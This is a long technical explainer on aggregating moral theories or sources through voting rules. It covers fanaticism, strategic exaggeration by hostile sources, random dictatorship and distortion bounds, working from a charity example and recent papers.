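Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* warns that small credences in high-stakes theories can "hijack our deliberations". Szabo and colleagues call a method *k-fanatical* if, for any starting theories and options, adding some theories with a combined credence of at most k can determine the whole ranking. They prove that the weighted sum is k-fanatical for every k, however small, because the added theory only needs large enough gaps between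 its scores. The exaggeration attack relies on the same arithmetic. A designer who sees only the scores cannot tell a theory with enormous stakes from one whose author inflated the numbers.

They propose two alternatives. The first is a *trimmed mean*, which drops the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. With k at 10 percent, it drops both deontological scores, and the robot goes left. It protects against theories with a combined credence of up to k, but not more. The second alternative picks the option with the highest weighted median, which no group of theories with less than half the credence can dominate in this way.

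In the charity example, trimming protects against one hostile source but not two. Suppose the hostile source reports 1,000 for H and 0 for everything else, and the designer drops the highest and lowest score for each option. The remaining eight scores add up to 6.8 for C, 5.2 for A, 4.5 for B and 0 for H, so C wins. If a second hostile source also reports 1,000 for H, one of the two inflated scores remains after trimming and H wins.

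The median's drawback is that a theory with more than half the credence always determines the result, however much is at stake for the others. Szabo and colleagues suspect that moderate trimming is best, which leaves some room for high stakes to count.

Rescaling both theories to run from 0 to 1 would also send the robot left. Szabo and colleagues reject this remedy because they assume the theories' scores are already on a common scale, so a large score is informative. The encyclopedia adds that capping moral value is hard to justify, since saving one person's life doesn't seem to matter less when others have already been saved.

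It also gives an argument that leads toward fanaticism. Suppose a program could either help one person, picked at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of being helped under either plan but would benefit more from the second, so the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem implies that the group should choose the second plan, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

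This argument takes the stakes as given. A designer who suspects that sources are inflating their scores has a reason to cap those scores, even if moral value has no limit. The random draw needs no cap because it uses only each source's favorite option. It would send the robot to the right-hand room 1 percent of the time whether the deontological theory scored the left room at −10,000 or at −10 million.

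### The threshold when scores have a limit

Suppose every score must lie between 0 and 1. The honest sources' average score for the best option, X, exceeds their average for a rival, Y, by d. Hostile sources hold a share e of the total weight. They help Y most by reporting 1 for Y and 0 for everything else.

The honest sources then give X a lead of (1 − e)d, and the hostile sources give Y a lead of e. X stays ahead of Y as long as e < (1 − e)d, which rearranges to

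e < d / (1 + d).

Y wins above this threshold and ties with X exactly at it. No other option can beat Y in either case, because none has a higher honest average than X and the hostile sources give them all 0.

With equal weights, each hostile source can close at most one point of X's lead, so the number of hostile sources has to exceed that lead. The nine honest sources in the charity example give these thresholds:

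| Rival to C | C's lead in points | d | Threshold share | Hostile sources needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.45 | 0.16 | 13.9% | 2 |
| B | 2.15 | 0.24 | 19.3% | 3 |
| H | 7.65 | 0.85 | 45.9% | 8 |

If two hostile sources want A to win, they raise its total from 6.2 to 8.2, which beats C's 7.65. The threshold cannot exceed 50 percent because d cannot exceed 1. H's threshold is close to that maximum because the honest sources all score H at 0 and all score C highly.

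The same inequality limits the damage. Hostile sources with a share e can install Y only if d is at most e/(1 − e). With 10 percent of the weight, they can lower the honest sources' average score by at most 0.11. At 25 percent, the limit is 0.33, and at 40 percent it is 0.67. These are averages, so some honest sources can lose much more. Moving from C to A lowers the score of each of the four sources that favor B by 0.55 and raises the score of each of the five that favor A by 0.15.

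Ordinary self-interested sources can cause the same switch. If two of the five that favor A report 0 for C instead of 0.85, C's total falls to 5.95, below A's 6.2. Neither could do this alone, so each has a reason to lie only if it expects another to lie too.

A designer doesn't know d, because some reports may be false, but can still check whether lies could have changed the result. Each liar can add at most one point to the winner's lead over any other option. If 1,000 sources report and the winner leads the runner-up by 60 points, up to 59 sources could be lying and the winner would still be the honest sources' best option. If the lead is smaller than the possible number of liars, the designer can't rule out that lies changed the result.

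### What a source controls under the random draw

If source i changes its report under random dictatorship, it moves exactly its own probability, pᵢ, from one option to another. A group of sources controls the sum of its members' probabilities, however the others vote.

The two rules therefore respond very differently as sources that want H join the nine honest ones:

| Hostile sources | Their share | Chance of H, random draw | Chance of H, average of 0–1 scores |
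|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 7 | 44% | 44% | 0 |
| 8 | 47% | 47% | 100% |
| 20 | 69% | 69% | 100% |

The draw gives each liar a small, fixed influence, while a bounded average gives liars no influence up to a threshold and control of the outcome above it. Averaging is much safer below the threshold. Seven hostile sources that want H have a 44 percent chance of getting it under the draw and no chance under averaging. The draw does better once the threshold is passed, since even 20 hostile sources would leave the nine honest ones a 31 percent chance of deciding.

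Under random dictatorship, the chance that a hostile source installs H also doesn't depend on how the honest sources rate H. If one source in ten is hostile, H is chosen 10 percent of the time, whether the honest sources consider it slightly worse than C or a disaster. Under averaging, the worse the honest sources consider an option relative to their best one, the more hostile sources it takes to install it.

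### A small probability can still be a large relative cost

In a large group, each source has only a tiny chance of deciding the draw, but whether its influence is harmless depends on how one measures influence, as Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues (2026) show in *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three*. If each of n voters is equally likely to be drawn, replacing one voter's ballot changes the probability of any result by at most 1/n. This limit is a fixed amount, so a single ballot can raise an option's probability from zero to 1/n. The exponential mechanism's limit is instead a multiple of the probability an option already has.

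Their second measure takes distance into account. Voters and candidates are points in a space, and the best candidate is the one with the smallest average distance from the voters. Removing one voter can change the lottery over candidates. The measure is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn the old lottery into the new one, divided by the best candidate's average distance from the voters. *Worst-case sensitivity* is the largest value that removing any one voter can produce.

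Suppose candidates *a* and *b* are a distance of 1 apart, with 99 voters at *a* and one at *b*. The draw picks *b* with probability 0.01, but never picks it if the lone voter is absent. Removing that voter therefore moves a probability of 0.01 over a distance of 1, for a shift of 0.01. The voters' average distance from the best candidate, *a*, is also 0.01, so the ratio of the shift to that average is 1. With a million voters and only one at *b*, both quantities would be one in a million, and the ratio would still be 1. Worst-case sensitivity under the draw therefore does not shrink as the group grows.

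Most voters in this example have little effect. If the removed voter is picked at random from the 100, the average ratio is 0.02, and Sakaue and colleagues prove that this average never exceeds 4/n under random dictatorship. The lone voter's effect is also small in absolute terms, but it almost doubles the expected cost, from 0.01 to about 0.02. When a designer could satisfy nearly everyone, even a rare draw of a hostile source may account for much of the remaining harm.

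Rules that don't use chance have a similar problem when the vote is close. With 51 voters at *a* and 50 at *b*, a majority vote picks *a*, but if one voter switches to *b*, it picks *b*. The probability of *a* falls from 1 to 0, however large the group is. Sakaue and colleagues show that if a rule without chance uses only rankings and has finite distortion, its worst-case sensitivity doesn't shrink as n grows.

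They also construct a randomized rule that avoids both problems. It draws a list of candidates at random, with exponentially higher chances for lists with lower worst-case costs, then picks a candidate at random from that list. With m candidates, its worst-case sensitivity is at most proportional to (log m + 1)/n. The rule shows that low sensitivity is possible, but it isn't practical because the proof relies on lists with at least a billion entries.

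### Majorities that exaggerate

A large group can also misreport its preferences to take what averaging would otherwise give a minority. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this in a proposal for self-driving cars. The Moral Machine project had asked millions of people whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers then proposed estimating a *preference vector* for each participant and averaging the vectors. Each vector assigns weights to the features of an outcome, such as the number of pedestrians killed, and the outcome's score is the sum of its weighted features.

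Averaging the vectors ranks outcomes the same way as averaging the scores they produce, so the proposal is the weighted-average rule with one report from each person covering many decisions. Feffer and colleagues give every vector a length of 1, so a liar can't exaggerate by reporting larger numbers and can only change the direction of their own vector.

Their model has a majority and a minority, and everyone in a group has the same true vector. If the decisions are equally likely to point in any direction, the fraction of cases on which two vectors disagree is proportional to the angle between them. The extended version of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives the minority's share of the disputed cases when everyone is honest:

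(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority).

For a 30 percent minority, this formula gives the shares in the second column below. The last two columns weight each case by how much it matters to the minority. On that scale, 1 means the minority always gets its way, 0 means it does no better than it would with coin flips, and −1 means it never gets its way.

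| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins, average | Disputes it wins, draw | Value to the minority, average | Value, draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% | 30% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 90° | 25.8% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 150° | 12.5% | 30% | −0.66 | −0.31 |

The minority wins less than its proportional share under averaging, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. When the groups are almost opposed, the minority's vector mostly cancels part of the majority's and barely changes its direction. Feffer and colleagues consider the proportional result of random dictatorship an advantage.

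Counting the disputes a minority wins can make averaging look worse for it than it is. Under averaging, a 30 percent minority wins a dispute when the gap between its two scores is more than 7/3 times the majority's gap, so it wins the disputes that matter most to it relative to the majority. At 30° and 90°, honest averaging is therefore more valuable to the minority than the draw, even though the minority wins fewer disputes. At 150°, the draw gives the minority both more wins and more value.

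Strategic reporting removes that advantage. A minority with share α can turn the average away from the majority's reported direction by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 25° for a 30 percent minority. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can tilt its own report the other way so that the average matches the majority's true vector.

The majority therefore wins every dispute in every *pure equilibrium*, where each group submits one definite report. At 90°, the minority's best report is its true one, but the share of disputes it wins still falls from 25.8 percent to zero because the majority misreports. The value to the minority falls from 0.39 to 0, compared with 0.30 under the draw.

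If the two groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, no pure equilibrium exists, meaning that whatever they report, at least one could do better by changing its report. This happens at angles of about 155° or more for a 30 percent minority, and about 125° or more for a 45 percent minority.

Taking the median of each coordinate would give stable and honest reports in this model, but the majority would win every dispute even without lying. The random draw also keeps reports honest, and it gives the minority a 30 percent chance of deciding. Feffer and colleagues still hesitate to recommend it because earlier writers objected to letting one randomly chosen person settle momentous questions, which may include the ethics of self-driving cars.

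The charity's majority has the same power if it acts together. If the five sources that favor A report 1 for it and 0 for everything else, A gets at least 5 points. The other four honest sources can give any other policy at most 4, so A wins whatever they report.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. This is plausible in their model because every report turns the average slightly, so each person can gain a little by exaggerating. The argument doesn't apply to the charity's nine honest sources, because none of them can overcome C's lead alone.

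## How much welfare a random draw gives up

How much welfare a random draw loses depends on what scores the sources can give. When scores run from 0 to 1 and there are many options, the draw can lose nearly all of the achievable welfare. When sources' dissatisfaction with the options instead behaves like a distance, the draw's expected total dissatisfaction is always less than three times the lowest possible.

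The distortion of a random draw depends on whether the designer measures satisfaction or dissatisfaction. For the charity's nine honest sources, an equal draw has an expected total score of 5.89, against 7.65 for C, so its distortion is 1.30. If the designer instead measures dissatisfaction, by subtracting every score from 1, the same draw has an expected total of 3.11, against 1.35 for C, and its distortion is 2.30.

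This example would be impossible if the costs had to be distances. A source that favors A would be 0.15 from C, and a source that favors B would be at B itself, also 0.15 from C. The first source could then be at most 0.3 from B, but its score for B implies a cost of 0.7. If 0.3 replaces 0.7 throughout, A has the lowest total cost, at 1.2. The draw's expected cost is then 1.33, and the distortion falls to 1.11. Sources that are all close to a compromise must also be fairly close to one another's favorites, so the draw can't do very badly by missing the compromise.

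### Scores from 0 to 1

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen consider many sources that each score their worst option 0 and their best 1. They find that with m options, the random draw guarantees a share on the order of 1/m of the highest possible total score.

With m ≥ 3 options, the draw's expected total is at least 1/(m − 1) of the best option's total. In the worst case, no source ranks the best option first, so the n first places go to the other m − 1 options. An option with k first places has a total of at least k and wins with probability k/n, so the draw's expected total is at least the sum of k²/n over these options. This sum is smallest, at n/(m − 1), when they all have equally many first places, and the best option's total can't exceed n. With four options, the draw guarantees at least a third of the best total in expectation, though the charity's honest sources get 77 percent.

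Picking an option blindly also guarantees a share of order 1/m, so using the reports helps the random draw little in the worst case. The pair vote guarantees even less, a share of order 1/m². Suppose there are ten options, and three of them are each the favorite of a third of the sources. Each source scores everything but its favorite close to 0 and ranks the other two popular options last. Any of the seven unpopular options then beats any popular one by two to one. A popular option wins the pair vote only if both options in the pair are popular, which happens one time in 15, while the random draw always picks a popular option.

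Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve on the draw with another strategyproof rule. With probability 3/4, it picks any option at random. Otherwise, it draws a source and picks at random from that source's top √m (rounded down) options. The rule guarantees at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4) of the best total. With 10,000 options, this is 0.037 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for the draw.

The proof first shows that the worst cases have all scores close to 0 or 1, then considers three possibilities. With 10,000 options, they are:

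- The best option's average score is at most 0.2. Blind picking is then good enough, because every source gives some option a 1 and the average score of all the options is at least 0.0001.
- Each source's scores add up to at least 5 on average. A blindly picked option then has an average score of at least 0.0005.
- Otherwise, at least 14.8 percent of the sources have the best option in their top 100, so the second part of the rule has a reasonable chance of finding it.

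The improvement has little practical value for short lists, because the rule's proven guarantee is better than the draw's only when there are about 60 or more options. With the charity's four policies, the rule would pick H 20 percent of the time, twice as often as the draw.

No strategyproof rule that uses only rankings can secure more than a share of order m^(−2/3). Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove this with an example in which the rankings don't reveal how good one option is. Suppose there are 1,001 options. Each of 1,000 sources has a different favorite, scores everything else near 0 and ranks option X last. Another 100 sources score X just below 1, but each ranks ten options above it, with no overlap between sources. X's total score is almost 100, and no other option's is much more than 2.

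Suppose a strategyproof rule reads one randomly drawn ballot and treats all options alike. If the ballot ranks ten options above X, the rule can give X at most a 1/11 chance of winning. Otherwise X would be more likely to win than one of those ten, and the source would gain by swapping the two on its ballot. X's overall chance is therefore below 1 percent, and the expected total is at most about 3. Rules that hold a vote between two randomly drawn options do no better, because they rarely draw X.

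*Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2019) closed the gap between m^(−3/4) and m^(−2/3). Lee's rule uses a coin flip to choose between the random draw and a random pick from one source's top m^(1/3) options, rounded down. With fewer than eight options, m^(1/3) rounds down to 1, so the rule is the same as the random draw.

Lee concludes that no better strategyproof rule is possible, but the proof covers only rules that use rankings. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's version also covers rules that use the scores on a single ballot. The question remains open for rules that combine scores from several ballots.

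Their general limit for such rules is much weaker: no strategyproof rule can secure 94 percent of the best total. The proof uses three sources:

| | Opera | Film | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Source 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Source 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |

A rule that secures 94 percent of 2.3 must pick the film with a probability of at least 0.54, so Source 1's expected utility is at most 0.838. If Source 1 reports almost 0 for the film, the film's total drops to 1.6 and the opera becomes the best option. The rule must now secure 94 percent of 2. Any lottery that does so gives Source 1 a true expected utility of about 0.88 or more, so Source 1 gains by lying.

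The limit is far lower if sources can give options equal scores and there are vastly more options than sources. The share of welfare that any strategyproof rule can guarantee then shrinks toward zero as the number of options, m, grows, at a rate of log log m / log m.

With three options and many sources, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen have much tighter results:

| Strategyproof rule | Share of the best total it secures |
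|---|---|
| Blind pick | 0.333 |
| Random draw | 0.5 |
| Pair vote | 0.5 |
| Best rule that uses one source's ranking | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Best rule that uses rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Best rule that uses one source's scores | 0.660 to 0.750 |

Reading scores therefore helps, even from a single ballot. The rule that reaches 0.660 uses the random draw 29 percent of the time and otherwise a *quadratic lottery*, which Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz designed. The lottery draws a source and looks at the score s of its second choice. It then picks the first choice with probability (4 − s²)/6, the second with probability (1 + 2s)/6 and the third with probability (1 − s)²/6. A source that reports r instead of s has an expected utility of

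(4 − r² + s + 2rs)/6,

which is highest when r = s, so honesty is best. If s is 0.8, the source gets its first choice 56 percent of the time, its second 43 percent and its third less than 1 percent.

All the strategyproof rules that guarantee more welfare than the random draw violate unanimity, as Hylland's theorem implies. Even if every source ranked the opera first, the quadratic lottery would sometimes pick something else.

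### Scores that add up to one

The draw does worse if each source's scores must sum to 1. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) reports that the draw's distortion is then of order m^1.5. Blind picking, which ignores every report, has a distortion of only order m, so the draw can do worse than blind picking.

This happens when most sources hardly care which option wins. Suppose there are 1,000 sources and 100 options, and each source has one point to divide among the options. One hundred sources each split their point almost evenly between a favorite and a compromise, X. The other 900 each spread theirs almost evenly over a favorite and 49 ordinary options, giving each about 0.02. The 49 ordinary options are the same for all 900 sources. Each group has its own set of 25 favorites and divides its first places equally among them.

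| Options | Number of options | Total for each | Chance that the draw picks one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Favorites of the 100 sources | 25 | 2 | 10% |
| Favorites of the 900 sources | 25 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Ordinary options | 49 | 18 | 0 |

The draw's expected total is 0.85, less than 2 percent of X's. Picking an option blindly would give 10. The draw gives a first choice the same weight whether the source values it at 0.5 or 0.02, and here most first choices are worth very little.

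The scale also affects which option is best. On a 0-to-1 scale, the 900 nearly indifferent sources would each give almost a full point to every ordinary option, so any of those options would beat X.

Ebadian and colleagues list the best distortions that rules using only rankings can achieve. The table below adds blind picking and the random draw, and ignores constant factors:

| Rule | Scores from 0 to 1 | Scores that sum to 1 |
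|---|---|---|
| Blind pick | m | m |
| Random draw | m | m^1.5 |
| Best strategyproof rule | m^(2/3) | √(m log m) |
| Best rule of any kind | √m | √m |

The bottom row shows that a rule using only rankings loses welfare even when every source is honest. It can miss the best option because rankings don't record how strongly sources feel. Requiring strategyproofness adds surprisingly little to this loss, especially when scores sum to 1. Most of the draw's extra loss comes from using only first choices. Randomness doesn't cause the loss, since the best deterministic rule that uses only rankings has a distortion of order m² when scores sum to 1.

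Ebadian and colleagues' own rule reaches √m on both scales. It uses committees containing an option that many sources rank highly, so large groups with strong preferences rarely lose out. The strategyproof *harmonic rule* almost matches it when scores sum to 1, but gives every option some chance, even one that every source ranks last.

### Costs that are distances

In the distance model, known as *metric distortion*, sources and options are points in a space, and a rule receives only each source's ranking of the options from nearest to farthest. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2016) proves that an equal draw among n sources has a distortion of at most 3 − 2/n.

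The bound follows from the triangle inequality. Let X be the best option, and suppose the draw lands on source j, whose favorite is Y. Another source i can reach Y by going to X, then to j, then to Y. Source j is at least as close to Y as to X, so

distance(i, Y) ≤ distance(i, X) + 2 × distance(j, X).

Averaged over all i and j, the right-hand side is three times the average distance to X. When i and j are the same source, which happens one time in n, that source's distance to Y is at most its distance to X, rather than three times that distance. This lowers the bound from 3 to 3 − 2/n.

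The bound is tight. Suppose X and Y are two units apart, nine sources sit on X, and a tenth is halfway between them but slightly closer to Y. The sources' total distance is about 1 from X and 19 from Y. The draw's expected total distance is therefore about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.8, which is 3 − 2/10 times the total for X. The loss is smaller when sources have clear favorites. If every source sits on its own favorite, as when a committee chooses one of its members, Anshelevich and Postl's bound falls to 2 − 2/n.

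No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Suppose two sources disagree about two options. One source may be located exactly at its favorite, while the other is almost halfway between the options. The sources' total distance to one option is then about three times their total distance to the other, and the rankings don't reveal which option is closer. A coin flip has a distortion of 2 in this case. Researchers have since found deterministic rules that achieve exactly 3, including *Plurality Veto*, in which options start with one point per first choice and sources take turns removing a point from their least favorite remaining option. The random draw guarantees slightly lower distortion than these rules, even though it uses only first choices and gives sources a reason to report honestly.

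A rule with finite distortion must satisfy unanimity, because if every source sits exactly on A, the total distance to A is zero and any chance of another option makes the ratio infinite. By Gibbard's theorem, random dictatorships are therefore the only strategyproof ranking-based rules with finite distortion when there are three or more options. The equal draw has the lowest distortion of these. In a group of ten, doubling one source's chance to 20 percent raises the worst-case ratio from 2.8 to at least 4.6, since that source could be the one halfway between X and Y. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply if all the sources and options lie on a line, and Anshelevich and Postl mention a strategyproof rule for that case by Michal Feldman and colleagues with a distortion of 2.

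Rules that use chance without being strategyproof can achieve a distortion below 3. Researchers conjectured in 2017 that a distortion of 2 was possible, but a 2022 result showed that no rule can get below 2.1126. In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues found a rule with a distortion of 2.753. Two independent papers lowered this to 2.5 in 2026, and a third then lowered it to about 2.14. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to 2.1248, just over 0.012 above the lower bound.

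Their rule extends maximal lotteries, which have a distortion of 3. A maximal lottery comes from a game in which two players each name an option and a randomly drawn source picks the winner. In a *stable 2-lottery*, one player instead draws two options from a lottery, the other names a single challenger, and a random source picks its favorite of the three. The voting rule then selects the outcome with a single draw from the first player's best lottery. This lowers the distortion to 7/3, or about 2.33. Cai and colleagues replace the number of draws with an adjustable function and choose one that nearly minimizes the distortion. They credit the main ideas of their analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

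Ensuring honest reporting gives up a modest amount of welfare in this model. The draw's worst-case cost is at most about 1.42 times (3/2.1126) that of the best possible ranking-based rule.

A designer who worries about a hostile source's favorite may also want to limit which options can win. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, showed that an equal draw from a short published list can beat 3, where the length of the list doesn't depend on the number of sources or options. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, proved that two options are enough if their probabilities can differ. In general their improvement on 3 is minuscule, but it is substantial when one option is popular. If a share r of the sources ranks the same option first, the distortion is at most

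3 − 2r²/(1 − r + r²).

In the charity example, half of the ten sources rank A first, so the bound is 7/3. The method would pick A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and would never pick H. It would still fail to pick C, and its guarantee doesn't apply to the charity's actual scores, because those scores can't be distances.

A rule chosen for one model can give up a lot of welfare if the other model is right. The harmonic rule has unbounded distortion when distances measure how much sources dislike options, because it may pick an option extremely far from every source. Gkatzelis and colleagues designed a rule that does well in both models. It usually picks the Plurality Veto winner, but sometimes draws a source and picks an option that the source prefers to that winner. Its distortion is only slightly above 3 for distances and close to √m for scores that sum to 1. The rule satisfies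 unanimity and isn't a random dictatorship, so it can't be strategyproof.

### Noisy votes

The bound of 3 − 2/n assumes that sources always rank options correctly by distance. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) studies sources that make mistakes, especially when two options are almost equally far away. In one version, a source's chance of naming an option first is inversely proportional to the square of the option's distance from the source.

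The draw's distortion then grows at least in proportion to √m. Suppose all the sources are 1 unit from the best option and 10 units from each of 100 others. Each of the others is a hundredth as likely as the best option to come first, but together they come first half the time. The drawn option's expected distance from each source is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 units, compared with 1 unit for the best option.

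Rules that compare options across many ballots can average out such mistakes. In the example, each source ranks the best option above any particular bad one 99 percent of the time, so in a large group the best option wins every head-to-head vote. The Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head votes, has a distortion of at most 2 in this model when there are many sources. Without noise its worst-case distortion is 5, so noise reverses the order of Copeland and the random draw. An honest mistake affects the draw the same way a lie does, because whatever the drawn source names wins.

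### Comparing the rules when sources lie

All these ratios compare the draw with the option that has the highest true total. The weighted-average rule is certain to find that option only if sources report honestly. A fairer comparison would let sources choose the reports that serve them best under each rule, then judge both outcomes by the sources' true values. Those reports are honest under the draw, but the designer has to predict them under averaging, usually by looking for an equilibrium.

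Range voting has some absurd equilibria. If three or more sources share a least favorite option, and all give it 1 and everything else 0, that option wins and no single source can prevent it. With such equilibria included, averaging can lose everything in the worst case, but it is reasonable to exclude them because no sensible source would give points to its least favorite option.

The remaining equilibria can be bad. Suppose 1,000 sources choose among 11 options. The sources form one group of 109 and nine groups of 99. Each group has its own favorite, scores the last option 0.9 and scores everything else 0.

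| Rule and reports | Winner | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, honest reports | The shared second choice | 900 |
| Averaging, each source scores only its favorite | The largest group's favorite | 109 |
| Random draw | A random source's favorite | About 100 |

The shared second choice has a total of 900 because all 1,000 sources score it 0.9.

Both sets of reports under averaging are equilibria, because no single source can change either result. If each source scores only its favorite, averaging becomes a plurality vote and does barely better than the draw. Averaging chooses the compromise here if sources support it, whereas the draw never does.

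The draw can also produce a higher total than averaging when sources misreport their scores. Suppose 51 sources score A 1 and C 0.9, while 49 score C 1 and A 0. C's true total is 94.9 and A's is 51. If the 51 sources all report 0 for C, averaging picks A by 51 to 49, and again no single source can change the result. The draw's expected total is 72.5. In the charity example, the same tactic by the five sources that favor A would reduce the honest sources' total from 7.65 to 6.2, still slightly above the draw's 5.89.

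Research on how often such outcomes occur mostly concerns other rules. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) studies plurality votes in which people repeatedly change their votes to get a better result. In the worst case, the welfare loss compared with honest voting grows in proportion to the number of voters, but on average strategic voting slightly increases welfare. Range voting can't produce such a gain, because the honest result already has the highest total. *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (2015) studies the related problem of assigning items to people. It proves that, with scores from 0 to 1, the worst equilibrium of any deterministic rule that always has a pure equilibrium can reduce welfare by a factor that grows with the number of people.

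A fair comparison also depends on whose welfare counts. The bounds above include every source, even hostile ones. Suppose nine honest sources sit on X and a hostile one sits on H, one unit away. The total distance from all ten sources to the outcome is 1 if X is chosen, and 1.8 in expectation under a random draw. If only the honest sources count, these totals fall to 0 and 0.9, so the ratio of the draw's expected total to X's is infinite.

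Excluding hostile sources from the total matters less when scores run from 0 to 1. If hostile sources hold a share e of the drawing probability, the honest sources' expected total is at least 1 − e times what it would be in a draw among themselves. Adding one hostile source to the charity's nine honest ones lowers the honest sources' expected total from 5.89 to 5.3 and raises the distortion from 1.30 to 1.44.

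## Harmful values and fake sources, which honest reporting does not remove

The hostile source in the charity example can do damage without lying. Under an equal random draw, it truthfully names H as its favorite, and H wins one time in ten. The nine honest sources average 0.589 under this rule. Given the same truthful report, and with scores limited to between 0 and 1, the weighted-average rule still picks C, which gives every honest source 0.85. Strategyproofness can't close this gap because it only removes reasons to lie.

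### Share times damage

Let p be the probability of drawing a hostile source and u the honest sources' average score in a draw among themselves. Let h be their average score for whatever the hostile source picks. Their expected score is then

(1 − p)u + ph = u − p(u − h).

The expected harm is the hostile share times the damage, p(u − h). In the charity example this is 0.1 × 0.654, or about 0.065. The draw loses another 0.196 because it never selects the compromise C, so the hostile source causes only about a quarter of the total gap.

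If H is a disaster, the expected harm is much larger than the loss from missing C. Suppose H poisons the food instead of diverting it, and every honest source now rates H 100 times as far below its favorite as before. The differences between A, B and C stay the same. In the old units, the expected harm rises to about 10, while the loss from missing C is still 0.196.

This change is hard to see in normalized scores, because H was already at 0 and stays there while the other policies move up toward 1. A source that favors A now gives C 0.9985 and B 0.993. On this scale, one hostile source can decide which of the three acceptable policies wins under averaging, because their totals over the honest sources differ by less than 0.04. Making H win would take nine hostile sources, one more than before. Under the draw, H's chance stays at 10 percent.

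Whether a small chance of disaster is worse than a moderate loss that is sure to happen depends on the same product, the hostile share times the damage. Suppose the charity could adopt a dull default policy instead of holding the draw, and this would leave each honest source 0.2 worse off than a draw among the honest sources. With a hostile share of 10 percent, the default is better once the damage exceeds 0.2/0.1 = 2. The damage from the original H is well below 2, while the damage from the poisoned food is far above it. With a hostile share of one in a thousand, the damage would have to exceed 200. If the scores represent preferences between lotteries, they already reflect how much each source dislikes gambling, so no extra penalty for risk is needed.

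A designer rarely knows the hostile share exactly. The draw's chance of picking H equals the expected share, while averaging's chance equals the probability that the share exceeds H's threshold, which is 45.9 percent when the honest sources have the charity's original scores. If the share is certainly 10 percent, the draw picks H 10 percent of the time and averaging never does. If hostile sources instead have a one in eight chance of holding 80 percent and otherwise hold none, the expected share is still 10 percent, but averaging picks H 12.5 percent of the time. With an expected share of 10 percent and this threshold, averaging can pick H at most 10/45.9, or about 22 percent, of the time.

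### One draw for good or a fresh draw each time

A system that makes many decisions can draw one source and use it for all of them, draw again for each decision, or do something in between. The table assumes 50 decisions and a 10 percent share for hostile sources.

| Draws | Chance that the hostile source makes at least one decision | Chance that it makes at least 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One, kept for all 50 decisions | 10% | 10% |
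| Five, each kept for ten decisions | 41% | 8% |
| Fifty | 99.5% | About 1 in 40 million |

The expected number of hostile decisions is five in every row. If each one does a fixed amount of harm regardless of the others, the three schedules are equally bad on average. A single draw is much safer if one bad decision is enough for a catastrophe. Fresh draws are safer if a hostile source needs sustained control to do serious harm, such as dismantling a charity's distribution network over many months.

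Fresh draws can also do badly when one decision limits the next. *Stay or Switch?* (Fujii, Oh and Sakaue, 2026) uses the distance model to study a group that always has one current option. In each round a challenger appears, the sources report which of the two they prefer, and the group keeps the current option or switches. The paper compares the total cost with that of the best option seen so far.

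In their example, adapted here to ten sources, nine sources sit at position 0 and one at position 1. The first option is at 0 and every later challenger is at 2. The lone source is equally far from 0 and 2, and it breaks ties in favor of the challenger. If the group draws a new source each round, it switches the first time it draws the lone source and can never return to 0, because no challenger is there. By round 50, the probability that the group has switched is 99.4 percent, and the expected total distance from the sources to its chosen option is 18.9 times that for the first option. If the group draws one source and keeps it, the ratio is only 2.8. As the number of sources grows, the ratios approach 99 and 3.

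The lone source isn't malicious and has almost no power in any one round. It does damage because it gets repeated chances to make a change that the others can't reverse. Majority voting in each round has the same worst case of 99 after 50 rounds, and Fujii and colleagues prove that the worst case of any deterministic rule grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

Keeping one source also has a weakness, because its choices reveal which source it is. Suppose source 1 sits at position 1, source 2 at position 2 and so on, and the challengers arrive at positions 1, 2, 3 and onward. The drawn source accepts each challenger until the options reach its own position, then rejects the rest. Anyone who sees the results and controls the next options can then design proposals for that source. The expected cost is still below five times that of the best option, in part because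 the proposer can't move the sources after learning which one decides. No rule that uses only comparisons between the current option and the challenger can guarantee a factor below five against such a proposer. The model leaves out bribes and threats, which would be easier to aim at a source that decides everything for years.

### Vetoes and limits on the options

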